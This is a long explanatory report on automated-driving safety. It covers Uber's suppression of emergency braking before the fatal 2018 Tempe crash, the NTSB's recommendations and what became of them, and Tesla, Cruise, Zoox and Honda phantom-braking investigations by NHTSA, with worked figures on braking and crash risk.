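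The two investigations agree that Uber had made its car less reactive, but they describe different parts of the software. The Information's sources described a filter for harmless objects, but the log does not support the idea that this filter caused the crash. The engineers' email described what the car did after it recognised an emergency.

### Could a prototype leave hard braking to its operator?

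Templeton, who had doubted parts of The Information's account, partly defended suppression after reading Business Insider's. He argued that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and that its developer depends on the safety driver, his term for the operator, to catch them. A competent safety driver would notice a pedestrian in the road early, see that the car was not slowing, and brake sooner and more gently than the software, so the car would seldom need to brake hard.

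He also questioned whether Uber had "disabled" anything. An early radar system that braked for stopped cars might also have braked at every bridge, making it unusable on the road. He argued that leaving such a system off is different from switching off a good emergency brake. A reader replied that turning something off is disabling it, whether or not it was a good idea. Templeton accepted that the leaks made it more likely that Uber had reduced a workable function, but he was still waiting for confirmation.

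His best comparison is with ordinary cruise control, which cannot detect pedestrians. People use it safely because they know watching for pedestrians is entirely their job. But Uber's car was harder to supervise because it normally steered and braked by itself and gave no immediate sign when it had reached its limits.

Templeton found it hard to think of a reason for the car not to alert the safety driver when it detected a probable but uncertain obstacle.

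In Tempe, an alert at the start of action suppression would have come too late to prevent the crash by braking, because full braking had to begin within the next tenth of a second. An alert for an uncertain obstacle could have come 3.8 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already in the road and Uber's software began switching between labels for her. A chime then would have given the operator up to 2.7 seconds to look up and start braking. Uber would have had to restrict such chimes to objects in or near the roadway, because labels change often and too many false alerts would have taught operators to hesitate.

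### Nobody whose main job was to check

At the time of the crash, the Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties, but no experience in safety management. The group had no formal safety plan setting out who should assess which risks.

Airlines handle this kind of decision through a **safety management system**, a formal procedure for finding risks and checking that the measures against them work. It has four parts:

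- Safety policy sets out the methods and who is responsible for what.
- Risk management identifies hazards and decides whether they need new controls.
- Safety assurance checks whether the existing controls work and looks for new risks.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

Under such a system, Uber would have had to assess the decision to suppress braking together with the decision to remove the second operator. The two were harder to defend together, because suppressing braking made the remaining operator more important, while removing the second operator made it more likely that nobody would be watching.

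To assure safety, Uber needed to check whether its operators were watching the road, and its cars already filmed them. Uber told the NTSB that managers made infrequent spot checks, usually after a report of a possible violation, but it had no record of how often. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's footage before the crash.

Even with these few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy made dismissal the penalty. Uber relied on operators as its main safeguard in an emergency, so it had good reason to review much more of its video.

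Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, also warned executives and lawyers about safety by email. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), he wrote that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, so Miller may also have been counting minor damage and manual driving. Business Insider describes another email from the same week, in which a lead safety driver complained about working conditions and mismanagement.

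Uber could have tested suppression without putting anyone at risk by replaying recorded drives and counting the real and false emergencies. But one employee called its simulation before the crash "almost nonexistent", and others said that each team ran its own track tests with nobody overseeing testing as a whole. Uber hired a simulation specialist only in February 2018. Later that year, it replayed the Tempe crash with revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had the kind of data it needed for a replay in 2017, though the later result does not show how that replay would have turned out.

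The unit's incentives discouraged careful checking. Some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said these applied to only a few people and had since ended. Uber also acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The unit had treated more miles without human help as a sign of a better car, which could make operators reluctant to take over when they should.

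### No permit to apply for

No regulator had to approve Uber's braking rules. In its September 2017 guidance, NHTSA listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to publish a report on how they handled them, but it neither required nor evaluated these reports. Uber submitted its first report in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

Arizona required even less of a test car with an operator than of an empty one. Under an order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, companies testing empty cars had to state in writing that they met a few basic conditions. Companies with an operator on board only had to follow the rules for ordinary vehicles, so Uber filed nothing. The state also relied on the operator but didn't ask how Uber made sure that operators paid attention.

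California already required a permit, operator training and earlier tests in controlled conditions, but according to the NTSB's summary, its requirements did not cover how the software should brake in an emergency. California also makes companies report how often their automated systems disengage. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer can improve its figures by raising the threshold at which the system disengages, which may make testing more dangerous. Uber's comfort target had the same problem, since a system scores better on a count of interruptions by interrupting less.

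The application that the NTSB later recommended to Arizona would have addressed the problem more directly. It would require a plan for inattentive operators and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. Experts reviewing such a plan from Uber could have asked why its software would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash, but only if Uber had described that rule in enough detail. A general safety report might well have left it out.

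### What became of the recommendations

NTSB issued its six recommendations on 11 December 2019 (NTSB, 2019). The table takes their statuses from NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* page, updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated driving on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
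| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed December 2020 |
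| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed |

Uber did the most, setting up a safety department, hiring experienced safety managers and starting to build a safety management system before it sold the unit to the self-driving company Aurora. It is unclear when the NTSB closed this recommendation. Its website gives 26 April 2024, but the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed it as already closed in an interview published by Aurora (2021). The NTSB had rated it "Exceeds Recommended Action", a rating that Sumwalt said only five other highway recommendations had received since 2010. Aurora had an interest in publicising this, but the praise came from the head of the agency that had criticised Uber.

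NHTSA refused both of the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA (2020) replied in March that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate this kind of information for safety, and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the NTSB to rate its response as acceptable, but the NTSB did not.

NHTSA had a point about the difficulty. Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, said investigators kept asking how to judge a company's safety measures without standards or assessment protocols, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. But even without an agreed measure of how well software perceives the road, a reviewer could have asked some of the most useful questions about Uber, such as how often managers checked the operator videos or what the car would do if it could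 not avoid a crash. In April 2026, the NTSB still listed no federal requirement for companies to manage safety risks when testing automated vehicles on public roads.

The NTSB's two recommendations to Arizona were still awaiting a response more than six years after it issued them. The state has since passed laws on notification and certification for automated vehicles, according to BTW Media (2026), but its system still relies largely on companies' own declarations.

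## What makes driver assistance brake for nothing

Driver assistance brakes for nothing when a sensor detects an obstacle that does not exist, when the software misjudges how far away something is, or when it wrongly expects another vehicle to enter the car's path. Manufacturers have reduced these errors partly by making cars ignore the kinds of signal that most often cause them, but some real hazards produce the same signals.

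### Slowing by cruise control and by AEB

Two functions in a Tesla can brake without the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes both as they worked in a 2015 Model S. Adaptive cruise control, a convenience feature, braked at up to 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). Automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked when it calculated that a frontal collision was unavoidable. It also sounded a chime and displayed the words "Emergency Braking in Progress".

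Most of the phantom braking that Tesla owners reported to NHTSA seems to have come from cruise control. A car braking at 0.5 g, the older car's limit, loses 20 mph in about 1.8 seconds, so only the most abrupt of the typical slowdowns (10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds) would have required harder braking. Drivers usually ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, but many AEB systems allow that too, so whether the car gave a warning is a better clue to whether cruise control or AEB braked.

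Press coverage has often treated the two as one problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* called phantom braking a glitch in forward collision warning and AEB, but NHTSA treats faults in those systems as a separate problem. The two did overlap somewhat in the 2015 car, where switching on cruise control also enabled an extra form of AEB for objects the camera could not classify.

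Cruise control is probably more prone to phantom braking than automatic emergency braking (AEB) because it reacts earlier. In track tests that NHTSA ran in 2016, cruise control generally braked enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead before AEB had to intervene. A false obstacle far down the road would also trigger cruise control first, and might disappear before AEB reacted.

### Radar echoes from bridges, signs and soda cans

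Metal reflects radar like a mirror, while wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to it, according to Tesla's blog post *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016). Dish-shaped metal also amplifies the echo, so a soda can with its concave base towards the car can look like a large obstacle. Manhole covers cause similar trouble because car radar is poor at measuring height, as Yoney explains in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (2021).

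Bridges and overhead signs are harder because they really are large. Suppose a road dips 4.5 metres to pass under a bridge with 5 metres of clearance, and the car's radar sits 0.5 metres above the road. Before the dip, the radar and the underside of the bridge are at the same height, so the bridge appears to block the way. Tesla wrote that GPS and map data were not accurate enough to tell whether the car would fit underneath, and that by the time the slope of the road changed, it would be too late to brake.

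Engineers can filter out most of these echoes by speed. On radar, a bridge, a sign or a can closes at the car's own speed, while a moving vehicle ahead closes more slowly. A car that discounts everything closing at its own speed will seldom brake for a bridge. But it will also discount a stopped car, and it may discount a truck crossing at right angles, because radar measures only movement towards or away from the car.

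### The truck at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Model S driving on Autopilot at 74 mph. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and Brown died.

On 30 June, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the car's radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid braking needlessly. But four weeks later, according to Shepardson's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016), Tesla staff told congressional aides that either the radar and camera had failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the system had discounted it as a structure like a bridge. Musk's tweet was no longer online by then, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

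The federal investigations did not confirm the overhead-sign explanation. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The explanation could still be right, because a filter that discarded the echo early enough might leave no record.

According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the Tesla's AEB braked only if the radar and the camera agreed, so the radar could not have triggered it alone even if it had kept the trailer's echo. The camera's software was trained to recognise vehicles from images of their backs, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. NHTSA noted that engineers had designed the classification software in the Tesla and comparable cars to avoid false braking.

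Tesla was not unusual in this. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none had designed AEB to brake for crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. According to an earlier industry study, such braking was not close to deployment, partly because it would probably increase false activations. NHTSA found no defect. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention.

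The car could have stopped without braking hard. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, during which the car travelled about 230 metres. Braking at 0.5 g, the limit for cruise control, would have stopped it in about 112 metres.

### Letting the radar brake alone

In September 2016, Tesla announced that its cars would begin to brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera. This addressed the weakness that the Williston crash had exposed, but it brought back the problem of false alarms from cans and bridges. To solve it, Tesla planned for the software to extract six times as many objects from the same radar. The software would then compare successive snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, to separate real objects from stray reflections. Finally, the cars would build a **whitelist**, a map of radar objects known to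 be harmless, adding an object's location after several cars had driven safely past it.

Tesla said that radar-only braking would start once data showed that false braking would be rare. The braking would be mild at first and reach full strength only when the system was about 99.99 percent certain of a collision. Under the decision rule for braking, that threshold implies that a needless full stop is about 10,000 times as bad as a missed hazard. The threshold is easier to defend if milder braking has already begun at lower certainty.

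A whitelist suits bridges because they don't move. But a truck may break down under a whitelisted bridge, and it could be hard to tell the truck from the bridge with a radar that measures height poorly. Tesla did not explain how its software would do this. The plan also did not end the false alarms. NDTV's *Tesla Drops Radar; Is Autopilot System Safe?* mentions drivers' complaints about cars that stopped abruptly under overpasses and bridges.

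### When radar and camera disagree

With two sensors, engineers have to decide what the car does when only one of them detects an obstacle. Suppose each sensor catches 95 percent of hazards and mistakes 1 percent of harmless objects for hazards, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree catches about 90 percent of hazards and brakes for 0.01 percent of harmless objects. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a hazard catches 99.75 percent but brakes for about 2 percent of harmless objects. At the time of the Williston crash, Tesla's AEB required both sensors to agree, and the company's September plan moved towards letting either one trigger braking.

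In 2021, Tesla eliminated conflicts between radar and cameras by removing the radar. Model 3 and Model Y cars delivered in North America from May that year used only cameras for driver assistance, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Musk argued that when radar and vision conflict, vision should be believed because it is more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

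Tesla had still found radar useful for checking the cameras. Its engineers used more than 200 triggers to find driving footage that the software had misread, and one trigger was a mismatch between camera and radar. A car without radar cannot provide that comparison, and it has no other kind of long-range sensor that could reveal a camera error.

Some Tesla engineers opposed removing radar because they feared more accidents when raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which relays a Washington Post investigation based on unnamed former employees. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports and IIHS withdrew or planned to withdraw their top safety endorsements from the affected cars. They were responding to the missing radar, not to evidence of phantom braking.

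### Shadows, flat images and misjudged distances

A camera records light and colour, and the software has to work out from them what is solid and how far away it is. The edge of a dark shadow across a bright road can resemble the edge of an object. Many drivers mentioned shadows in their complaints, which fits this kind of error, but NHTSA did not say it had confirmed shadows as the cause.

Other mistakes are better documented. Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* describes a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* summarises a study in which researchers made Autopilot stop a Model X in the middle of the road by hiding a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard. Radar would be little help here, because only a camera can read a sign.

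Camera-based systems can also misjudge distance. Software can calculate distance by comparing images from two cameras set well apart, but Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that Tesla's front cameras are probably too close together for that. The software must then learn to judge distance from cues such as size and perspective. Leaf Jiang, whose company develops the two-camera method, pointed out that an adult at 50 metres can look like a child at 25 metres.

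*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured how errors in estimated distance affect braking in simulation. When the software overestimated distances by 20 percent, it braked half a second later on average in highway scenes. When it underestimated them, emergency braking became 46 percent more frequent.

The same study inserted phantom obstacles into highway scenes, and the car made an emergency stop in 41.8 percent of runs. That figure does not measure how often false obstacles appear on real roads. In 72.6 percent of the stops, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a rule that ignored obstacles that brief would have prevented most of them. With that rule, a car at 70 mph would travel about nine metres further before braking for a real obstacle.

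### Oncoming trucks and neighbouring cars

A car can also brake needlessly for a real vehicle. A Washington Post analysis cited by the Inquirer found that about a third of the complaints described slowdowns on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as an oncoming truck in the distance.

A small error in predicting an oncoming truck's direction can put its predicted path in the wrong lane. A truck doing 60 mph travels 80 metres in the three seconds before it meets the car. If its predicted direction is off by 2.6 degrees, its predicted position after those 80 metres is 3.6 metres too far to one side, about the width of a lane. On a bend, software that assumes the truck will continue in a straight line can easily make an error of that size.

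Prediction errors occur even when the sensors work perfectly. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple automatic emergency braking program on drone recordings of real traffic. They gave it the exact position and speed of every road user within its field of view. It predicted paths up to five seconds ahead from each vehicle's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If it kept predicting a collision for more than 0.3 seconds, it braked partially when the collision was less than 1.6 seconds away and fully when it was less than 0.6 seconds away.

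| Roads | Distance driven by cars | Brake events | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 35,961 km | 0 | – |
| Highway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | 1,484 km |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | 17 km |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | 3.6 km |

The table leaves out a small university campus, where the program braked once, and 108 events that could not be judged because the recording ended too soon. Some drivers may have avoided a real collision by braking, so not every event was necessarily false. The program was also much cruder than a production system. The pattern still makes sense, though. A car leaving a roundabout is about to straighten out, but software that assumes a constant rate of turn will predict that it keeps circling, perhaps into another car's path.

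The highway result needs careful interpretation, since most of the Tesla complaints came from fast roads. The program predicted many collisions on highways, but none that would happen within 1.6 seconds. Cruise control reacts earlier than AEB, so it might have slowed for some of them.

To limit false alarms, Betschinske and Peters made their program ignore oncoming vehicles. A production car with the same filter would not brake for distant oncoming trucks on two-lane roads, but it would also fail to brake for a driver who had drifted onto the wrong side.

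Researchers disagree about what counts as a false activation. Some call braking necessary if the driver would expect it, others if the situation was dangerous enough, and others only if a collision would have followed without it. Measured rates therefore depend on the definition as well as the car. They can also rest on very few cases. In the simulations for *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the emergency brake activated needlessly in 4 of 18 harmless trials with a braking vehicle ahead, and 18 trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

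### How much the missing radar explains

In the summary that closed its Tesla investigation in 2026, NHTSA wrote that the company's data showed "some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This describes timing, and NHTSA did not say how much of the phantom braking the change accounted for, compare cars with and without radar, or identify the fault in the software.

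The timing of the complaints only loosely matches the removal of radar. Complaints began to climb in November 2021, about six months after Tesla first delivered cars without radar and days after it recalled Full Self-Driving software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking. NHTSA noted that complaints also rose with publicity, including the recall and the opening of its own investigation.

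Removing the radar can't explain every case. One driver quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said her 2021 Model S braked at random when traffic came towards her. Tesla kept radar in the North American Model S until February 2022, according to Motor Authority, so her car must have been built with it.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates to reduce unexpected slowing, and complaints eventually dwindled although the cars still had no radar. NHTSA did not say what the updates changed. If they improved how the software recognised shadows, they could have reduced false alarms without causing it to miss more hazards. If they raised the threshold for braking or made the car wait longer before braking, they may have reduced false alarms partly by slowing the car's reactions to real obstacles.

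## What investigators found about phantom braking

NHTSA investigated phantom braking in Teslas for more than four years and closed the case in June 2026 without a recall. Its figures are good evidence that the slowdowns seldom led to crashes, but weaker evidence that Tesla's software updates solved the problem. NHTSA published no measure of whether the updates made the cars miss more real hazards. Needless braking has been more dangerous in some other vehicles. It contributed to collisions in two robotaxi fleets, and Honda owners have alleged dozens more.

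### From 354 complaints to 25,900 reports

NHTSA opened the inquiry, PE22-002, on 16 February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars of the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners wrote that the car could brake without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive. NHTSA initially estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. The final number was 695,000, probably because Tesla was still building 2022 models then.

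In its closing summary, NHTSA counts 314 complaints at the opening of the investigation and does not explain the difference. The complaint list in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) seems to leave out some that were on the opening list. NHTSA may have removed reports it later judged to be duplicates or to describe a different problem.

| At closure, 29 June 2026 | Number |
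|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 |
| Reports from Tesla | 25,731 |
| Total without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Crashes, injuries and deaths | 0 |

Tesla had about 22 times as many reports as NHTSA, and all but 169 of the complaints to NHTSA duplicated reports Tesla already had. If NHTSA had looked only at its own complaints, it would have greatly underestimated how often owners noticed the problem.

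The number of affected cars is less clear. NHTSA counts 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but does not specify which reports that count covers. If it covers all of them, the average affected car had about seven reports, and the problem affected about 0.5 percent of the 695,000 cars. If every report came from a different car, the share would be 3.7 percent. Neither figure includes cars whose drivers never reported the problem.

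At least some of the slowdowns were false alarms, not drivers' misperceptions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, mentions 148 clips that an earlier review, apparently Tesla's own, had identified as showing false-positive slowdowns. NHTSA does not say how many clips the reviewers examined, so the number can't be turned into a rate.

### How hard the cars braked

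Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Dividing the speed lost by the time gives the average deceleration, here in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity:

| Speed lost | In 1 second | In 2 seconds | In 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.46 g | 0.23 g | 0.15 g |
| 20 mph | 0.91 g | 0.46 g | 0.30 g |

The decelerations range from 0.15 g, which slows the car noticeably but not violently, to 0.91 g, which is about as hard as the Uber Volvo could brake on the dry road in Tempe. Most combinations of speed loss and time are within the 0.5 g limit of cruise control in the 2015 Model S, but a loss of 20 mph in one second would be emergency braking.

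Startled drivers may misjudge the speed and the time, so measurements would be more reliable. In its July 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration, the braking time, and the car's speed before and after braking in each of the 148 clips. NHTSA did not publish the answers.

NHTSA also changed its definition of the defect. In the letter, the alleged defect included false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. In the closing summary, NHTSA described the defect as slowing by cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and called it "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking (AEB). It had asked Tesla to state whether AEB had braked in each reported incident, but did not publish the result. The public therefore cannot tell how many reports involved needless emergency braking, which would be the most dangerous kind.

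### What the lack of crashes shows

NHTSA considered the hazard low because the slowdowns did not push the cars out of their lanes and did not shorten the distance to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

A simple calculation supports this for drivers who keep a normal distance. If the driver behind slows by the same amount a moment later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. Losing 20 mph with a delay of 1.5 seconds shrinks the gap by about 13 metres, however quickly the Tesla slowed. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres and would be in little danger. A driver half a second behind has a gap of only 16 metres and would hit the Tesla if the delay were two seconds.

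Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator to end the slowdown, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. A driver looking at a phone might respond later, and the car would lose more speed.

The number of reports also puts an upper limit on the average slowdown's crash risk. A common statistical rule puts the true rate of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 25,900 reports, that limit is about one crash per 8,600 slowdowns. Cruise's robotaxis had about one crash per 760 hard-braking events, a rate that would have produced about 34 crashes in 25,900 slowdowns. Even allowing for some missing reports, the typical Tesla slowdown was probably less dangerous than hard braking by a Cruise car.

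But the reports were not independent trials, and NHTSA may not have heard of every crash. A Tesla owner hit from behind might report it only to an insurer and blame the other driver. The total risk also depends on how many slowdowns there were, including unreported ones, and NHTSA published no estimate.

Two fatal crashes show how hard it is to trace a collision to needless braking. On 6 October 2025, a truck hit a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and the car's driver died. The highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In the report, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been on but blacked out the crash description and the software version. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a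 freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a similar death in Mesa, Arizona, a few weeks later.

Neither crash by itself is evidence of phantom braking. The reports cover crashes in which driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may have stopped the car, or the car may have stopped for some other reason. The Florida car was also too old to be part of PE22-002, and the cars in that inquiry slowed without stopping. But if a false alarm caused either stop, police and reporters could not find out without the data Tesla withheld.

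### Did the updates work?

Tesla released software versions 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March to reduce unexpected slowing. NHTSA reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure is about one for every 37,000 cars.

The figures start almost two years after the updates, and NHTSA gives no yearly totals for 2022 or 2023. The published figures therefore cannot show whether complaints fell sharply in the spring of 2022, which would be good evidence that the updates worked. But complaints do not seem to have stopped quickly. At most 67 of the 1,182 complaints to NHTSA date from 2024 or later, and 314 came before the inquiry opened, so at least 801 arrived between mid-February 2022 and the end of 2023. Some of those must have come before the March update, and others may have described slowdowns from months earlier.

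Publicity makes the trend in complaints harder to interpret. Complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, and NHTSA noted that their timing matched the publicity. An owner who reads about phantom braking is more likely to report it, even if the car brakes no more often than before. Fading news coverage may also explain part of the drop in complaints that NHTSA cited when closing the case.

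Owners may also have become used to the slowdowns, stopped using cruise control or sold their cars. The count includes only cars from 2021 and 2022, so it would not show whether newer Teslas had the same problem. In the July 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on cars from 2023 and 2024 for comparison, but it did not mention those cars in the closing summary.

Still, a drop this large is hard to explain without a real improvement. Owners of nearly 700,000 cars filed hardly any reports, even though the case stayed open and complaining to NHTSA remained easy. The figures do not show which updates helped, or by how much.

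In a letter of 30 May, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla to list every software version released between May 2021 and December 2023, with its purpose and expected effectiveness, and to chart how many cars had received each version. Combined with the dates of the complaints, these data could have shown whether slowdowns became rarer as each update reached more cars. If NHTSA did this analysis, it did not publish the results.

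### The error NHTSA did not report on

NHTSA could not tell from the drop in complaints whether the updates also made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. Such a change might not lead to more crashes either, because AEB or the driver would usually brake if cruise control reacted too late to a stopped vehicle. To detect the change, NHTSA would have needed to know whether drivers and AEB had to step in more often after the updates. It did not ask for this information in its two letters from 2024, and the closing summary gives no figures on missed hazards.

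NHTSA investigated missed hazards in Teslas separately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns an inquiry, opened in October 2024, into crashes in which Full Self-Driving may not have detected that its view of the road was poor or warned the driver adequately. This preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. It concerned a later period and a much wider range of cars, and it did not test the effects of the 2022 updates.

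NHTSA asked Honda what requirements it had set for its emergency brake, including the false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve, according to American Honda's 2024 response. This curve shows the share of real hazards a detector catches at each false alarm rate as its threshold changes. By comparing curves from before and after an update, investigators could see whether the detector had improved or the manufacturer had only raised the threshold. Honda marked much of the material it supplied as confidential.

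Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the probe because the hazard was low and incidents had dropped substantially. These are reasons not to order a recall over false alarms, but they don't rule out that reducing false alarms led to missed hazards. NHTSA kept the right to take further action.

### Needless braking in other vehicles

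NHTSA has dealt with several similar cases, with different results:

| Vehicles | What braked | Number of vehicles | Collisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | Driver assistance | 695,000 | None identified | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Teslas with one version of Full Self-Driving (Beta) | AEB | 11,704 | None known to Tesla | Recall, October 2021 |
| Cruise robotaxis | Automated driving system (ADS) | 1,194 | 10 | Recall, August 2024 |
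| Zoox robotaxis and test cars | ADS | 258 | 4 | Recall, March 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | About 3 million | 47 alleged | Apparently still open |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 3 alleged | Apparently still open |

Tesla recalled cars in 2021 without knowing of a single crash, so the number of collisions does not explain the outcomes. Recall 21V-846 began after Tesla released a new software version to drivers testing Full Self-Driving late on Saturday 23 October 2021, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘recalls’ 11,704 vehicles...* (2021). The cars began to give false collision warnings, and some braked for no reason. Tesla uninstalled the version and started sending out a corrected one on the Monday.

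Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* traces the fault to an inconsistency that could make the software calculate a negative speed for other vehicles, as if they were moving the wrong way. For example, if two cars 40 metres apart are both doing 65 mph, the gap between them stays the same. But if the software in the rear car calculates that the front car is coming towards it at 10 mph, the gap appears to be closing at 75 mph, with a collision 1.2 seconds away. No reasonable threshold would filter out an apparent emergency this severe, so Tesla had to correct the calculation.

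In the recall, Tesla had found a specific fault in AEB, which can stop a car suddenly, and could remove the fault within days. Gizmodo reported that the company knew of no crashes but accepted that the braking could increase the risk of being hit from behind. In PE22-002, the larger case, the braking was usually milder, and NHTSA never publicly identified a single fault. These differences make the two outcomes understandable, but they also mean that a recall does not reliably show which problem affected more drivers.

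### Robotaxis that braked with someone close behind

NHTSA opened its Cruise inquiry in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. In each, the robotaxi had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. All three robotaxis had a safety driver on board.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three ways this could happen. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind.

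The first two are especially dangerous because someone close behind both triggers the false alarm and makes it more harmful. A count of false alarms that ignores traffic would therefore understate the danger.

Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. The company said it had shown NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that software updates had reduced the rate further. Cruise did not publish the rates in its recall report, so outsiders cannot check the comparison, which also depends on what counts as unexpected braking. Cruise linked eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 to the problem, while NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes involving hard braking.

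Even if Cruise was right about the rates, NHTSA had reason to ask for a recall, because a car can brake unexpectedly less often than a human driver and still have a fault that its manufacturer can fix. Cruise had already fixed this one, through updates in 2023 and during the months after October 2023 when it had suspended operations.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Zoox on 10 May 2024, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of the company's test cars. On 24 April in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake a test car, when the car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it and the motorcyclist hit it. Zoox introduced a temporary measure the next day, but on 28 April a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco hit another test car.

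In Las Vegas, the cyclist was real, but the software reacted too strongly. It needed to predict more accurately whether the cyclist would enter the car's path, or brake more gently while that was uncertain. Requiring more evidence that the cyclist existed would not have helped.

Zoox had sent corrected software to all affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA published no figures on whether Tesla's or Zoox's cars had become slower to brake for real hazards. Such figures matter more for a robotaxi, which may have no driver to brake if the software fails to.

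### Honda's emergency brakes

Five days after opening the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA opened one into Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, a form of AEB. The Honda inquiry covered about 1.7 million CR-Vs and Accords at first, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. In April 2024, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of a defect investigation, and added later model years, bringing the total to about 3 million vehicles.

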